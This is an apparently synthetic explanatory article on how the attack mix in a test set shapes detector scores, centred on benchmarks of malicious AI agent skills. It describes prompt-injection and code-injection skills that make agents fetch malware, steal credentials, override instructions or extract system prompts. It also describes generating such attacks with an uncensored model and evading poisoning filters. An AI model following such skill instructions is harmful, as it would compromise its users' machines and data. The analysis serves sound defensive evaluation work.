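# Test-set coverage when evaluating attack detectors: in-the-wild and synthetic benchmarks

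## Why a detector's score depends on the attacks in the test set

An attack detector is a program that labels an input as an attack or as benign. The input may be a file, an e-mail, network traffic or a record of an AI agent's actions. Virus scanners are the best-known kind. Some newer detectors look for prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Others inspect agent skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent written instructions and scripts to run. Testers compare detectors by running them on a test set of attacks and harmless inputs with known labels, then counting how many of the attacks each detector flags.

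A test set can contain in-the-wild attacks, which real attackers released and someone later collected, and synthetic attacks, which researchers or their programs made for testing or training. The mix can greatly change a detector's score. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, on malicious agent skills. It flagged 21.6% of the full benchmark, which is mostly synthetic, and 87.9% of the part collected in the wild.

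### What testers count

Many detectors compute a number for each input, such as the probability that it is an attack, and flag the input when the number reaches a threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, defines a miss as an attack whose probability falls below a threshold fixed in advance. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs.

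Some detectors can refer a doubtful input to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Testers then have to decide whether a referral counts as a detection, and their choice can change the score greatly. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence for a standard that connects language models to outside tools. In a single run, the defence caught 94.77% of attacks if referrals count as detections and 0.80% if they do not.

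Once every input has one of two verdicts, four counts describe the whole test. Here are the counts for an invented detector A:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Benign inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 875 of 1,000, or 87.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 875 of 925, or 94.6%. Precision is calculated from both rows of the table, so it falls when attacks make up a smaller share of all inputs (their prevalence). *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, notes that injections are rare in deployment.

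Recall uses only the top row, so it doesn't depend on what share of the inputs are attacks. Adding a million harmless inputs would leave it at 87.5%. But recall does depend on which attacks are in the test set, so it is not a fixed property of the detector.

Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking of detectors on one test set matches their ranking on another. It is the number of detector pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Five detectors form ten pairs, so if two pairs change order between test sets, tau is (8 - 2) / 10 = 0.6.

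### Overall recall is a weighted average

Suppose a test set holds N attacks, of which Nₖ belong to type k, and the detector flags Dₖ of those. Overall recall R is the sum of all the Dₖ divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by Nₖ gives

R = Σ (Dₖ / N) = Σ (Nₖ / N) × (Dₖ / Nₖ) = Σ wₖ rₖ

Here wₖ is type k's share of the attacks and rₖ is the detector's recall on that type. The shares form the attack mix, which depends on whoever assembled the test set and not on the detector.

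Suppose we compare detector A with a second detector, B, on code attacks, which carry a malicious program, and instruction attacks, which consist only of text. A works by matching known malicious code, so it detects almost no instruction attacks. B detects somewhat fewer code attacks than A but many more instruction attacks.

| | Recall on code attacks | Recall on instruction attacks | Overall recall, 90% code attacks | Overall recall, 50% code attacks |
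|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Detector B | 80% | 70% | 79.0% | 75.0% |

A scores 8.5 points higher than B on one test set and 17.5 points lower on the other, although neither detector has changed. If w is the share of code attacks in the test set, the two scores are equal when 0.95w + 0.20(1 - w) = 0.80w + 0.70(1 - w), which gives w ≈ 0.77. A therefore scores higher on any test set with more than about 77% code attacks.

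Under this formula, a detector's overall recall always lies between its lowest and highest recall on a single attack type. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking of two detectors only if each has higher recall than the other on at least one type. If B had been better on both types, A could not have scored higher overall on any mix, provided both were tested on the same mix.

Real detectors do swap ranks when the mix of attacks changes. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters that search a model's training data for examples planted by an attacker, and reports recall separately for nineteen attacks. With all nineteen weighted equally, average recall is 46.90% for an existing filter called VDC and 36.54% for another, CLIPScore. On just the first five attacks in the results, the averages are 83.7% for VDC and 97.7% for CLIPScore. Most of that reversal comes from one attack, targeted poisoning,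 on which CLIPScore finds every planted example and VDC finds 32%. VDC also discards about five times as much clean data as CLIPScore, which recall doesn't measure. The paper's new filter has a recall of at least 90% on each of the nineteen attacks, so its overall recall would be at least 90% on any mix of them.

Medical researchers, who call recall "sensitivity", have been arguing about the same thing since 1978. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) use "spectrum effect" for a difference in a test's accuracy between kinds of patient or stages of disease. In their data on the cervical smear test, 355 women had the disease. The smear detected it in 70% of the 70 who came for routine screening and 93% of the 285 whom doctors had referred after an earlier abnormal result. The weighted average is about 88%, which would mislead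 anyone planning a screening programme. Screening patients made up 74% of all the women, but they have a weight of only 20% in the average because they made up 20% of those with the disease. A detector's average recall likewise weights each kind of attack by its share of the attacks, not its share of the traffic. Part of the gap between the two groups of women arose because the people reading the slides knew the patients' histories. When pathologists read the slides blind, the figures were 75% and 89%.

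The identity is exact for any one test set, but using it to predict recall on another set requires assuming that attacks of a given type are about equally hard to detect in both. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, give a case where this assumption fails. The same pathologists used a microscope to look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples from Portugal and Mozambique, following one protocol, with a DNA test as the reference. They found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese group (96.2%) and 63 of 95 in the Mozambican group (66.3%). A plausible explanation is that more of the Mozambican infections were mild. Among infections found by both methods, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal. Nobody could grade the infections that the pathologists missed, so this explanation is unconfirmed.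 If "infected" were the only type in the taxonomy, the identity would predict equal recall in the two countries, but the measured recall differed by 30 percentage points.

### Coverage and representativeness

The attack space is the set of all attacks that a test's results are meant to apply to. Nobody can list them all, so researchers divide the space along a few dimensions, such as what the attack does and how it arrives. This division is called a taxonomy, and each combination of values is a cell. Guo and colleagues, for instance, divide malicious agent skills into 108 cells.

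Coverage is the share of cells for which the test set holds enough samples to measure detection. The audit in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* found that two of the test set's 31 attack-type labels account for 3,393 of the 3,479 malicious records, while fifteen have one record each. With one record, measured recall can only be 0% or 100%. Even with 95 infections in the Mozambican group, Lunet and colleagues had a 95% confidence interval from 55.9% to 75.7%.

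Representativeness is how closely a test set's attack mix and benign inputs match what the detector will meet in a stated deployment. People often use the word "representative" for coverage as well. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trace this confusion back to surveys by the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, who in 1979 identified six uses of "representative sample". One use is a miniature, which keeps the proportions of the population. Another is coverage, nicknamed "Noah's Ark" by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, which requires something from every part of the population but not in proportion. A third is an assertion without any supporting reasoning, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard still found in a 2021 dataset paper.

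A test set that represents the attacks a company receives can differ greatly from one that covers every type of attack. Suppose a company tests its mail filter using a taxonomy of ten attack types. Last year, 96% of the attacks that reached the company were fake invoices with a malicious attachment, 4% were links to false login pages, and none were of the other eight types. A tester who draws 500 attacks in those proportions, and adds the company's ordinary mail, has a representative test set with 480 fake invoices, 20 login links and no examples of the other eight types. A second tester creates 50 attacks of each type. This set covers the whole taxonomy, but fake invoices make up only 10% of its attacks, compared with 96% of those the company received.

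Suppose the filter catches 99% of fake invoices, half of the login links and 10% of everything else. Its recall is 97.0% on the first set and 22.9% on the second, and both figures are correct. The company could calculate the first figure from the second tester's results by weighting the recall in each cell by its own share of attacks in that cell. It could not use the first tester's results to calculate recall for the eight cells that tester left empty, whatever weights it applied.

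An in-the-wild set contains only attacks that people noticed in the places they looked. Many of these may also belong to one campaign, a group of samples from a single attacker or template, so the set may not be representative. A synthetic set covers only the kinds of attack that its makers thought of and managed to produce.

### Which claim does the score support?

Whether 97.0% or 22.9% is the better figure depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Validity is the technical term for whether a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the inference, not of the test, and writes the step as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M together with assumptions A yields an inference I. If an assumption is false, the inference can fail even when the measurement is flawless. *Measurement to Meaning*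 (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes the same view of AI evaluation and quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

This problem also affects benchmarks outside attack detection. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when a benchmark does not capture the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues analyse attack success rates, the share of attacks that succeed against an AI system. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity that is defined only for a stated distribution of attacks. Two rates are comparable when their underlying quantities are. They give the analogy of a trial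 that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix. Recall, the share of attacks a detector catches, also depends on the distribution of attacks, so 90% recall for one detector and 80% for another do not show which is better if they were tested on different attack mixes.

In image recognition, models have largely kept their ranking when the test set changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that models scored about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. One would expect this if a model that is better on some photographs tends to be better on most. The ranking of attack detectors is probably less stable, because detectors that rely on different evidence, such as known malicious files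 or the meaning of a text, can easily be strong on different attacks. Their order then depends on the mix of attacks in the test set.

People who quote a detector's recall usually have one of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a detector catches today's attacks is about a deployment, so the test set has to be representative of that deployment. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for generalising from a test sample: the data are independent of the model under test, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. In-the-wild samples can fail all three. The detector's vendor may already have added the collected files to its list of known threats. Five hundred near-copies from one campaign are closer to one observation than to five hundred, and few samples may remain once the copies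 are removed.

To support the claim that **the detector catches every listed type**, a test set has to cover every type, but the mix of attacks doesn't matter. Salaudeen and colleagues call this coverage of all relevant cases content validity. The tester has to report recall for each type and look at the lowest values, because a detector with 95% recall overall may catch nothing of a type with few samples. Synthetic samples also have to be about as hard to detect as real attacks of the same type, which is the assumption that failed for the stomach infections.

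The claim that a detector will catch next year's attacks depends on what Salaudeen and colleagues call predictive validity, the ability of a test to forecast later outcomes. They say that change over time can undermine a result. An in-the-wild set contains past attacks. A synthetic set may also include types that attackers have yet to try, which helps if attackers turn to those types rather than to ones the set omits. The direct way to test the claim is to freeze the detector and score it on attacks that appear afterwards.

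A quicker but weaker substitute is to have someone who knows the detector try to evade it. *TraceGuard* includes such a trial, with uneven results. Spreading one attack's planted text over two alternative wordings cut the filter's recall from 100% to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. Changing both the images and the wording of another attack cut recall to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate with no filter from 87.40% to 8.07%.

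## Malicious agent skills: how the collected and generated test sets were made

An agent skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, and any scripts the skill uses. SKILL.md contains a short description and the instructions. At the start of a session, the agent reads the descriptions of its installed skills. When a user's request matches one, the agent loads that skill's instructions, follows them and runs any scripts they call for. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, date the format to October 2025, when it appeared in the programming agent Claude Code. They note that the scripts run with all the privileges of the user who installed the skill. Most people find skills through public registries such as ClawHub, which lists more than 64,000.

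Guo and colleagues distinguish three attack vectors. In code injection, the harmful part is a program. One skill presented as a calculator contains a script that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. In prompt injection, the harmful part is text. One skill for building mobile apps begins with a policy that restricts the agent to one fixed reply and forbids it to explain what it is doing. In a mixed attack, the instructions tell the agent to prepare something, such as a configuration file, and a script then uses it to do the damage, so neither the text nor the script has to look malicious on its own.

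Scanners have trouble detecting malicious skills because legitimate skills also install software, run commands and direct the agent's behavior. Whether a step is malicious often depends on whether the advertised task requires it.

### The attacks collected in the wild

Registries often remove a malicious skill soon after someone reports it, and the reports tend to leave out the files. For example, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by the security company Snyk, describes 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, but Snyk did not release the samples.

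Guo and colleagues therefore collected the names of reported skills and accounts from security blogs, vendor advisories and incident lists. They searched ClawHub and its mirrors for those skills, then for other skills by the same accounts or with similar tags and topics. If a registry had removed a skill, they rebuilt its earlier versions from the history of the repository that hosted it and checked each version against the original report. Two researchers then read the code and text of every skill, confirmed that it was malicious and classified it under the taxonomy. The resulting set contains 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts.

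Most of the 703 skills do much the same thing: 609 (86.6%) deliver malware, and 607 (86.3%) use a fake prerequisite, a program that the user or agent supposedly has to install before the skill will work. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills (81%). The next most common behaviours are credential theft (33 skills), data theft (18) and privilege escalation (15), which means gaining more control over the computer than the user granted. Only 12 skills target the agent's goals, its identity or the order of priority among its instructions. The paper's abstract describes the set as dominated by a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign, but the body of the paper counts 247 skills (35%) with that theme.

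The search method may have added to this concentration. Once a report named an account, the researchers looked through everything else it had published, so one prolific attacker could contribute hundreds of skills.

Many of the 703 wild skills are probably copies, too. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged skills from 13 public sources and looked for repeated texts. It found 3,430 distinct texts among MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious records, so 514 are repeats. About 597 of the records contain only 90 distinct texts, which accounts for 507 of the repeats. Those 90 texts also appear in another collection whose malicious skills all come from the wild, so the 597 records probably all belong to MalSkillBench's wild set. If they do, that set contains only about 200 distinct texts. Some of the copies may still have different scripts, since the comparison appears to cover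 only the instruction file.

It is also hard to say how many of the wild attacks use code and how many use text, because the answer depends on how one labels skills that tell the agent to fetch malware. Guo and colleagues report that code injection makes up the large majority and that prompt injection is nearly absent. But their own example of prompt injection, a skill called google-workspace, tells the agent to download and run a fake helper program, which is the same trick that 86.3% of the wild set relies on. The malware is code, but it sits outside the skill, which contains only text asking the agent to fetch it. If all such skills were labelled as prompt injection, the wild set would be mostly prompt injection. The count of 609 malware-delivery skills doesn't depend on this choice.

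An earlier set of 157 skills has a similar lack of variety, though Liu and colleagues collected it differently. In January 2026 they crawled 98,380 skills from two registries and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something that warranted a closer look. Two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. Guo and colleagues count 86 of the 157 (55%) as part of a single upload of skills that impersonate brands such as Spotify and LinkedIn. Because the set came from a crawl of whole registries, a search by author cannot explain this concentration, which suggests that attackers do publish in bulk.

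The labels in that set are uncertain. The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, and the researchers took this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) later found benign skills among them on further human review. The crawl also missed attacks. Two researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that need several sessions to take effect, which suggests about 80 such attacks among all the rejected candidates. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds allowed.

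Other wild collections have a very different attack mix. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills from seven registries, 89.8% of which steal data. The researchers found them by running their own detector and checking the 620 skills it flagged, so the collection contains only attacks that this detector can find. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 82 hidden malicious skills are mainly meant to steal credentials and install malware. A detector's recall "in the wild" could therefore vary considerably between collections.

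### The generated attacks

To cover attacks that are rare or absent in the wild set, Guo and colleagues divided the attack space by vector, behaviour and method of insertion. Nine of their behaviours harm the computer or its user directly:

- data theft, credential theft and remote code execution
- malware delivery, persistence (surviving a restart) and reverse shells, which give an attacker a command line on the victim's machine
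- ransomware, resource abuse and privilege escalation

Code injection, prompt injection and mixed attacks can each deliver any of these nine behaviours. Six others act on the agent's reasoning, so only prompt injection can deliver them. The six are replacing the agent's role, bypassing its safety rules, overriding its instructions, extracting its system prompt, redirecting its goal and inserting false content into its output.

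The methods of insertion depend on the vector. Malicious code can go into a new script, at the end of an existing script, inside one of its functions, or in a code block within SKILL.md. A malicious instruction can shape the whole skill, occupy one to three sentences, or hide in comments and invisible characters. In a mixed attack, the text can have the agent download a file, write a configuration file or fetch some content, which a script then uses. Multiplying behaviours by methods for each vector gives the number of cells:

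9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 36 + 45 + 27 = 108

One cell, for example, is ransomware delivered by prompt injection in one to three sentences.

A program then generated skills for every cell in a loop of generation, verification and feedback:

1. The program retrieves two examples of the behaviour. Those for the first nine behaviours come from 3,026 malicious Python packages, and those for the other six from 20,961 prompt-injection texts.
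2. It picks a harmless skill as a disguise from a pool of 3,458 popular ones on SkillsMP, another marketplace.
3. A modified version of the language model Qwen3.5-35B, which no longer refuses harmful requests, writes the malicious skill. It also lists the signs that should appear if the attack works, such as contact with a certain domain.
4. OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, receives a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. It runs in an isolated container for up to 360 seconds while monitoring tools record its files, processes and network connections.
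5. The verifier looks for the expected signs. If it rejects the skill, it returns a reason and a suggestion, and the model tries again, up to three times.

The verifier uses two layers of evidence. The first is a set of fixed rules. For code injection and mixed attacks, they check whether the expected domain, file or command appears in the recorded activity. For prompt injection, they look for certain phrases or signs of refusal in the agent's reply. The second layer is another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which reads the evidence and gives each expected behaviour a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose m(e) is true when the rules find behaviour e, and c(e) is the model's confidence in it. The verifier accepts a skill if, for at least one expected behaviour,

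m(e) is true or c(e) ≥ 0.7

A skill can pass when the agent carries out only one of the expected behaviours. For example, if those behaviours are reading a key file and sending it to an attacker, reading the file can be enough.

| Vector | Cells | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Mean accepted per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 36 | 1,425 | 1,346 | 94.5% | 37 |
| Prompt injection | 45 | 1,714 | 1,300 | 75.8% | 29 |
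| Mixed | 27 | 618 | 568 | 91.9% | 21 |
| All | 108 | 3,757 | 3,214 | 85.5% | 30 |

Every cell has at least one accepted skill, but cell sizes vary widely within prompt injection, although Guo and colleagues call the coverage approximately balanced. The 27 prompt-injection cells for the first nine behaviours average 13 skills each, while the 18 for the agent-specific behaviours average 52. In a cell with 13 skills, one miss lowers measured recall by almost 8 percentage points.

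The malicious part of MalSkillBench consists of 3,214 generated skills (81%), 703 wild skills (18%), and 27 skills from the test suites of existing detection tools. Prompt injection accounts for 40% of the generated skills because of how many candidates the researchers produced and how many passed.

### How far the verification can be trusted

Running each skill before accepting it is a strength of the benchmark, because a model asked to write malware may produce something that doesn't work, and a detector should not lose points for ignoring it. The evidence for code injection is solid, with a median of seven matching signs per accepted skill.

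But a rejected attack may still be harmful. The verifier rejected 543 candidates, 414 of them prompt injections, after they failed on one agent, but another agent might have followed them. Attacks that wait for a later session would also tend to fail the test, and Liu and colleagues found real attacks of this kind when they reviewed the rejected candidates. Hidden instructions had the lowest acceptance rate, at 62.5% for text concealed in comments or invisible characters, compared with 89.7% when the injection shaped the whole skill.

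Guo and colleagues attribute such differences to the attacks themselves, since every candidate went through the same procedure. This is only partly convincing. The examples for the agent-specific behaviours come largely from collections of attacks on chatbots, which may transfer poorly to skills, while the code examples come from real malicious packages. The verifier also uses different evidence for each type of attack. It checks code injection against recorded system activity but relies mainly on a language model's judgement for prompt injection. Either difference could contribute to the gap between 94.5% and 75.8%, as could the difficulty of the attack.

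The model judges prompt injection from the agent's written reply, even when the injected instruction asks for an action such as stealing a file. The paper defends these labels by noting that 99.7% of accepted prompt injections have a confidence above 0.7, but this is nearly guaranteed because 0.7 is the threshold for acceptance. The median confidence of 0.97 is more informative, although a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

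The human review of 300 accepted skills, 100 for each vector, is a better check. Two researchers judged every skill to be malicious and correctly labelled. If 3% of the prompt-injection labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would be error-free less than 5% of the time, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. The reviewers were checking existing labels and could see the pipeline's evidence, which may have made them more likely to agree. They also did not judge whether the attacks had worked.

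For prompt injection, GPT-5.4-mini sorts each agent's response into one of three outcomes: the injection changed the agent's behaviour, the agent recognised the injection and refused it, or the agent behaved normally. The verifier accepts a skill in the first two cases. This is defensible for testing detectors, because a skill that tries to take over an agent is malicious even if one agent resists. However, it means 75.8% is not the success rate of the attacks, and the published totals do not separate successful injections from refused ones. An injection that an agent recognises is also probably easier for a detector built on a language model to recognise. Keeping those injections while dropping the ones that had no visible effect may make the prompt-injection part of the benchmark easier than it should be.

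Two of the tested detectors, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and the language-model version of Cisco's Skill Scanner, also use GPT-5.4-mini, the verifier's model. An attack that this model fails to recognise is less likely to enter the benchmark, so those two detectors may be tested on fewer of the attacks they would miss. The attacks missed in the two roles overlap only partly, because the model reads what the agent did when verifying and the skill's files when detecting. Both detectors still miss a fair number of prompt injections. Repeating the verification with a different model would show how large the advantage is.

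### The benign skills

To measure false positives, Guo and colleagues took 4,000 skills from ClawHub in descending order of downloads. They reasoned that a false alarm on a popular skill affects the most people, and that attackers most often imitate popular skills. All 4,000 had passed the registry's security screening, but the researchers did not review them one by one, as they had done with the attacks collected in the wild.

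That screening includes VirusTotal, one of the detectors in the benchmark. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* describes the screening as a language-model assessment combined with VirusTotal. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, also list VirusTotal results beside the registry's final verdicts. A skill that VirusTotal had flagged was therefore less likely to be in the benign set, which may help explain why VirusTotal raised only 4 false alarms on that set.

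The screening also misses some attacks, since *MalSkills* found malicious skills in several registries, including ClawHub. If any of the 4,000 skills is malicious, a detector that correctly flags it will be scored as producing a false positive. Wang and colleagues left all 4,000 out of their merged benchmark's main benign pool, which requires better evidence than a clean scan or the absence of a marketplace warning.

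The harmless skills come from ClawHub, while the generated attacks imitate skills from SkillsMP, so a detector trained on MalSkillBench could learn to tell the two sources apart instead of learning what an attack looks like. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test data came from the same collections, and 62.4% when the test skills came from collections it had not seen. This problem mainly affects anyone who trains a new detector on the benchmark, because the detectors that Guo and colleagues tested are ready-made tools.

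Almost exactly half of MalSkillBench's skills are malicious, compared with 157 of the 98,380 (0.16%) in the crawl by Liu and colleagues. A detector's precision on the benchmark therefore does not carry over to the crawl. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 95% on the benchmark. With 0.16% of skills malicious, as in the crawl, its precision would be 0.00144 / (0.00144 + 0.04992), or 2.8%.

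### SkillTrustBench

SkillTrustBench, from Tencent Zhuque Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, mixes real and artificial material within individual skills. Its makers started with 62,652 real skills, removed unsuitable ones, balanced the sample and inserted attacks, which left 5,520 cases. The totals in Wang and colleagues imply that 2,619 of the 2,863 malicious cases (91%) have an artificial attack inserted into an existing skill or task. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which presents the benchmark, describes the cases as real-world artifacts, which is true of many of the host skills but not of most of the attacks.

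SkillTrustBench's labels rest on weaker evidence than MalSkillBench's in one respect. According to Wang and colleagues, its malicious labels are based on how the makers constructed the case or on inspection of the files, whereas MalSkillBench has evidence from running the skills. But SkillTrustBench has a more careful treatment of doubtful skills. Besides 2,863 malicious and 1,643 normal cases, it has 1,014 suspicious ones, and one of its nine risk categories covers insecure code written without harmful intent, such as a password left in a script.

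The public ranking, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, uses a subset of 556 cases and combines the 285 malicious and 105 suspicious ones into one positive class. A detector can therefore lose recall by failing to flag a skill that is carelessly written but not malicious. MalSkillBench has no suspicious class, so recall on the two benchmarks measures different things.

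## Malicious agent skills: how the ranking changed with the test set

Guo and colleagues tested ten skill scanners on MalSkillBench. They ran two of them both with and without a language model, making twelve configurations in total. Each configuration labelled all 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The ranking changed when the researchers recalculated recall on only the 703 malicious skills found in the wild.

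### Results on the full benchmark

| Configuration | Method | Recall | False alarms (of 4,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
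| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | Rules | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

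The three configurations with the highest recall use a language model to read a skill's instructions and scripts together. All three find many attacks but also raise hundreds of false alarms on harmless skills that do similar things. Snyk's scanner and VirusTotal look for narrower signs, such as a suspicious dependency or a known malicious file. They rarely flag harmless skills but miss more than 70% of malicious ones.

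SkillScan-Security reaches 84.0% recall by flagging most skills, both malicious and harmless. Skill Security Scan flags harmless skills more often than malicious ones, so reversing its verdicts would slightly improve its results. VirusTotal ranks ninth by recall but sixth by accuracy, the share of all skills it labels correctly, because half the skills are harmless and it passes nearly all of those.

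In their abstract, Guo and colleagues write that the strongest detector reaches 98.4% recall on code injection but collapses on prompt injection and on attacks against the agent's reasoning. Their own results contradict this. Sentry's full mode has 98.4% recall overall, and it does almost as well on prompt injection as on code:

| Recall by attack vector | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed |
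|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

Sentry's full mode also has recall above 91% on each of the fifteen behaviours. Recall falls to 35.8% for AI-Infra-Guard and 32.1% for Cisco's language-model version on one behaviour, inserting false content into the agent's output.

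The weakness of Sentry's full mode is its 937 false alarms. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, as in the registry crawl by Liu and colleagues, only about one in 150 of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

### Recall on the wild skills

The full benchmark includes the wild set, so comparing recall on the two understates how differently a scanner treats wild skills and the rest. VirusTotal flagged 851 malicious skills in the full benchmark. Its wild recall of 87.9% means that 618 of these were among the 703 wild skills. It therefore flagged 233, or 7.2%, of the other 3,241, which consist of 3,214 generated skills and 27 from tool test suites. The same subtraction works for any scanner with a known wild recall.

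| | Full benchmark | Wild skills | All other malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | 98.4% | about 96% | about 99% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 89.4% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 18.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 7.2% |

Wild skills make up 17.8% of the malicious skills, so

R(full) = 0.178 × R(wild) + 0.822 × R(other)

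R(wild) − R(full) = 0.822 × (R(wild) − R(other))

Every gap between the full and wild figures is therefore 82% of the gap between wild skills and the rest. For VirusTotal, Guo and colleagues report a 66-point gap between the full and wild figures, which corresponds to an 81-point gap between wild skills and the rest.

Sentry's full mode caught at least 648 skills in the wild set, or 92%, counting only the four most common behaviours: 591 of 609 skills, 27 of 33, 15 of 18 and 15 of 15. It therefore ranks above VirusTotal, although Guo and colleagues name Cisco and VirusTotal as the leaders in the wild.

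The actual recall of Sentry's full mode on wild skills is probably about 96%. The recall figures by attack vector appear to cover only the generated skills. For AI-Infra-Guard, they imply 344 misses, and adding its 183 misses on wild skills gives 527, exactly its total. By the same calculation, Sentry's full mode missed 35 generated skills, so at most 29 of its 64 misses can be wild skills.

Ranked by recall, these five configurations partly keep their order across the two tests, so Guo and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the rankings as almost opposite. Of the ten pairs, six keep their order and four reverse, which gives a Kendall's tau of (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2, whereas fully opposite rankings would give −1. Sentry and Cisco's language-model version take the top two places on both tests, while VirusTotal and Snyk overtake AI-Infra-Guard. The rules-only versions of Cisco and Sentry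 start with low recall and lose between 13 and 21 points in the wild, so they stay well below all five.

AI-Infra-Guard's fall comes almost entirely from malware-delivery skills, which account for 165 of its 183 misses in the wild set. Guo and colleagues suggest that its language model has little to analyse when a skill is only a short file naming a fake dependency. However, Cisco's scanner uses the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and flagged all 609 malware-delivery skills, so the short text cannot be the whole explanation. The instructions each scanner gives the model, or its rule for turning the model's answer into a verdict, probably matter too.

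GPT-5.4-mini helped verify the generated set, which could bias the set towards scanners that use the same model. If this gave them a large advantage, both AI-Infra-Guard and the language-model version of Cisco's scanner should do better on generated skills than on those found in the wild. AI-Infra-Guard does, but Cisco's scanner does worse.

### What VirusTotal caught

| Behaviour | Wild skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Recall |
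|---|---|---|---|
| Malware delivery | 609 | 605 | 99.3% |
| Credential theft | 33 | 3 | 9.1% |
| Data theft | 18 | 3 | 16.7% |
| Privilege escalation | 15 | 1 | 6.7% |
| All others | 28 | 6 | 21.4% |
| Total | 703 | 618 | 87.9% |

Without malware delivery, VirusTotal's recall in the wild would be 13 of 94, or 13.8%. These counts support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that VirusTotal scores high because one behaviour dominates the wild set. But a change in the mix of behaviours cannot explain the whole gap.

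Suppose VirusTotal caught 99.3% of malware delivery and 13.8% of everything else in both sets. Malware delivery makes up 220 of the 3,214 generated skills, so VirusTotal's recall on the generated skills would be

(220 / 3,214) × 99.3% + (2,994 / 3,214) × 13.8% ≈ 20%

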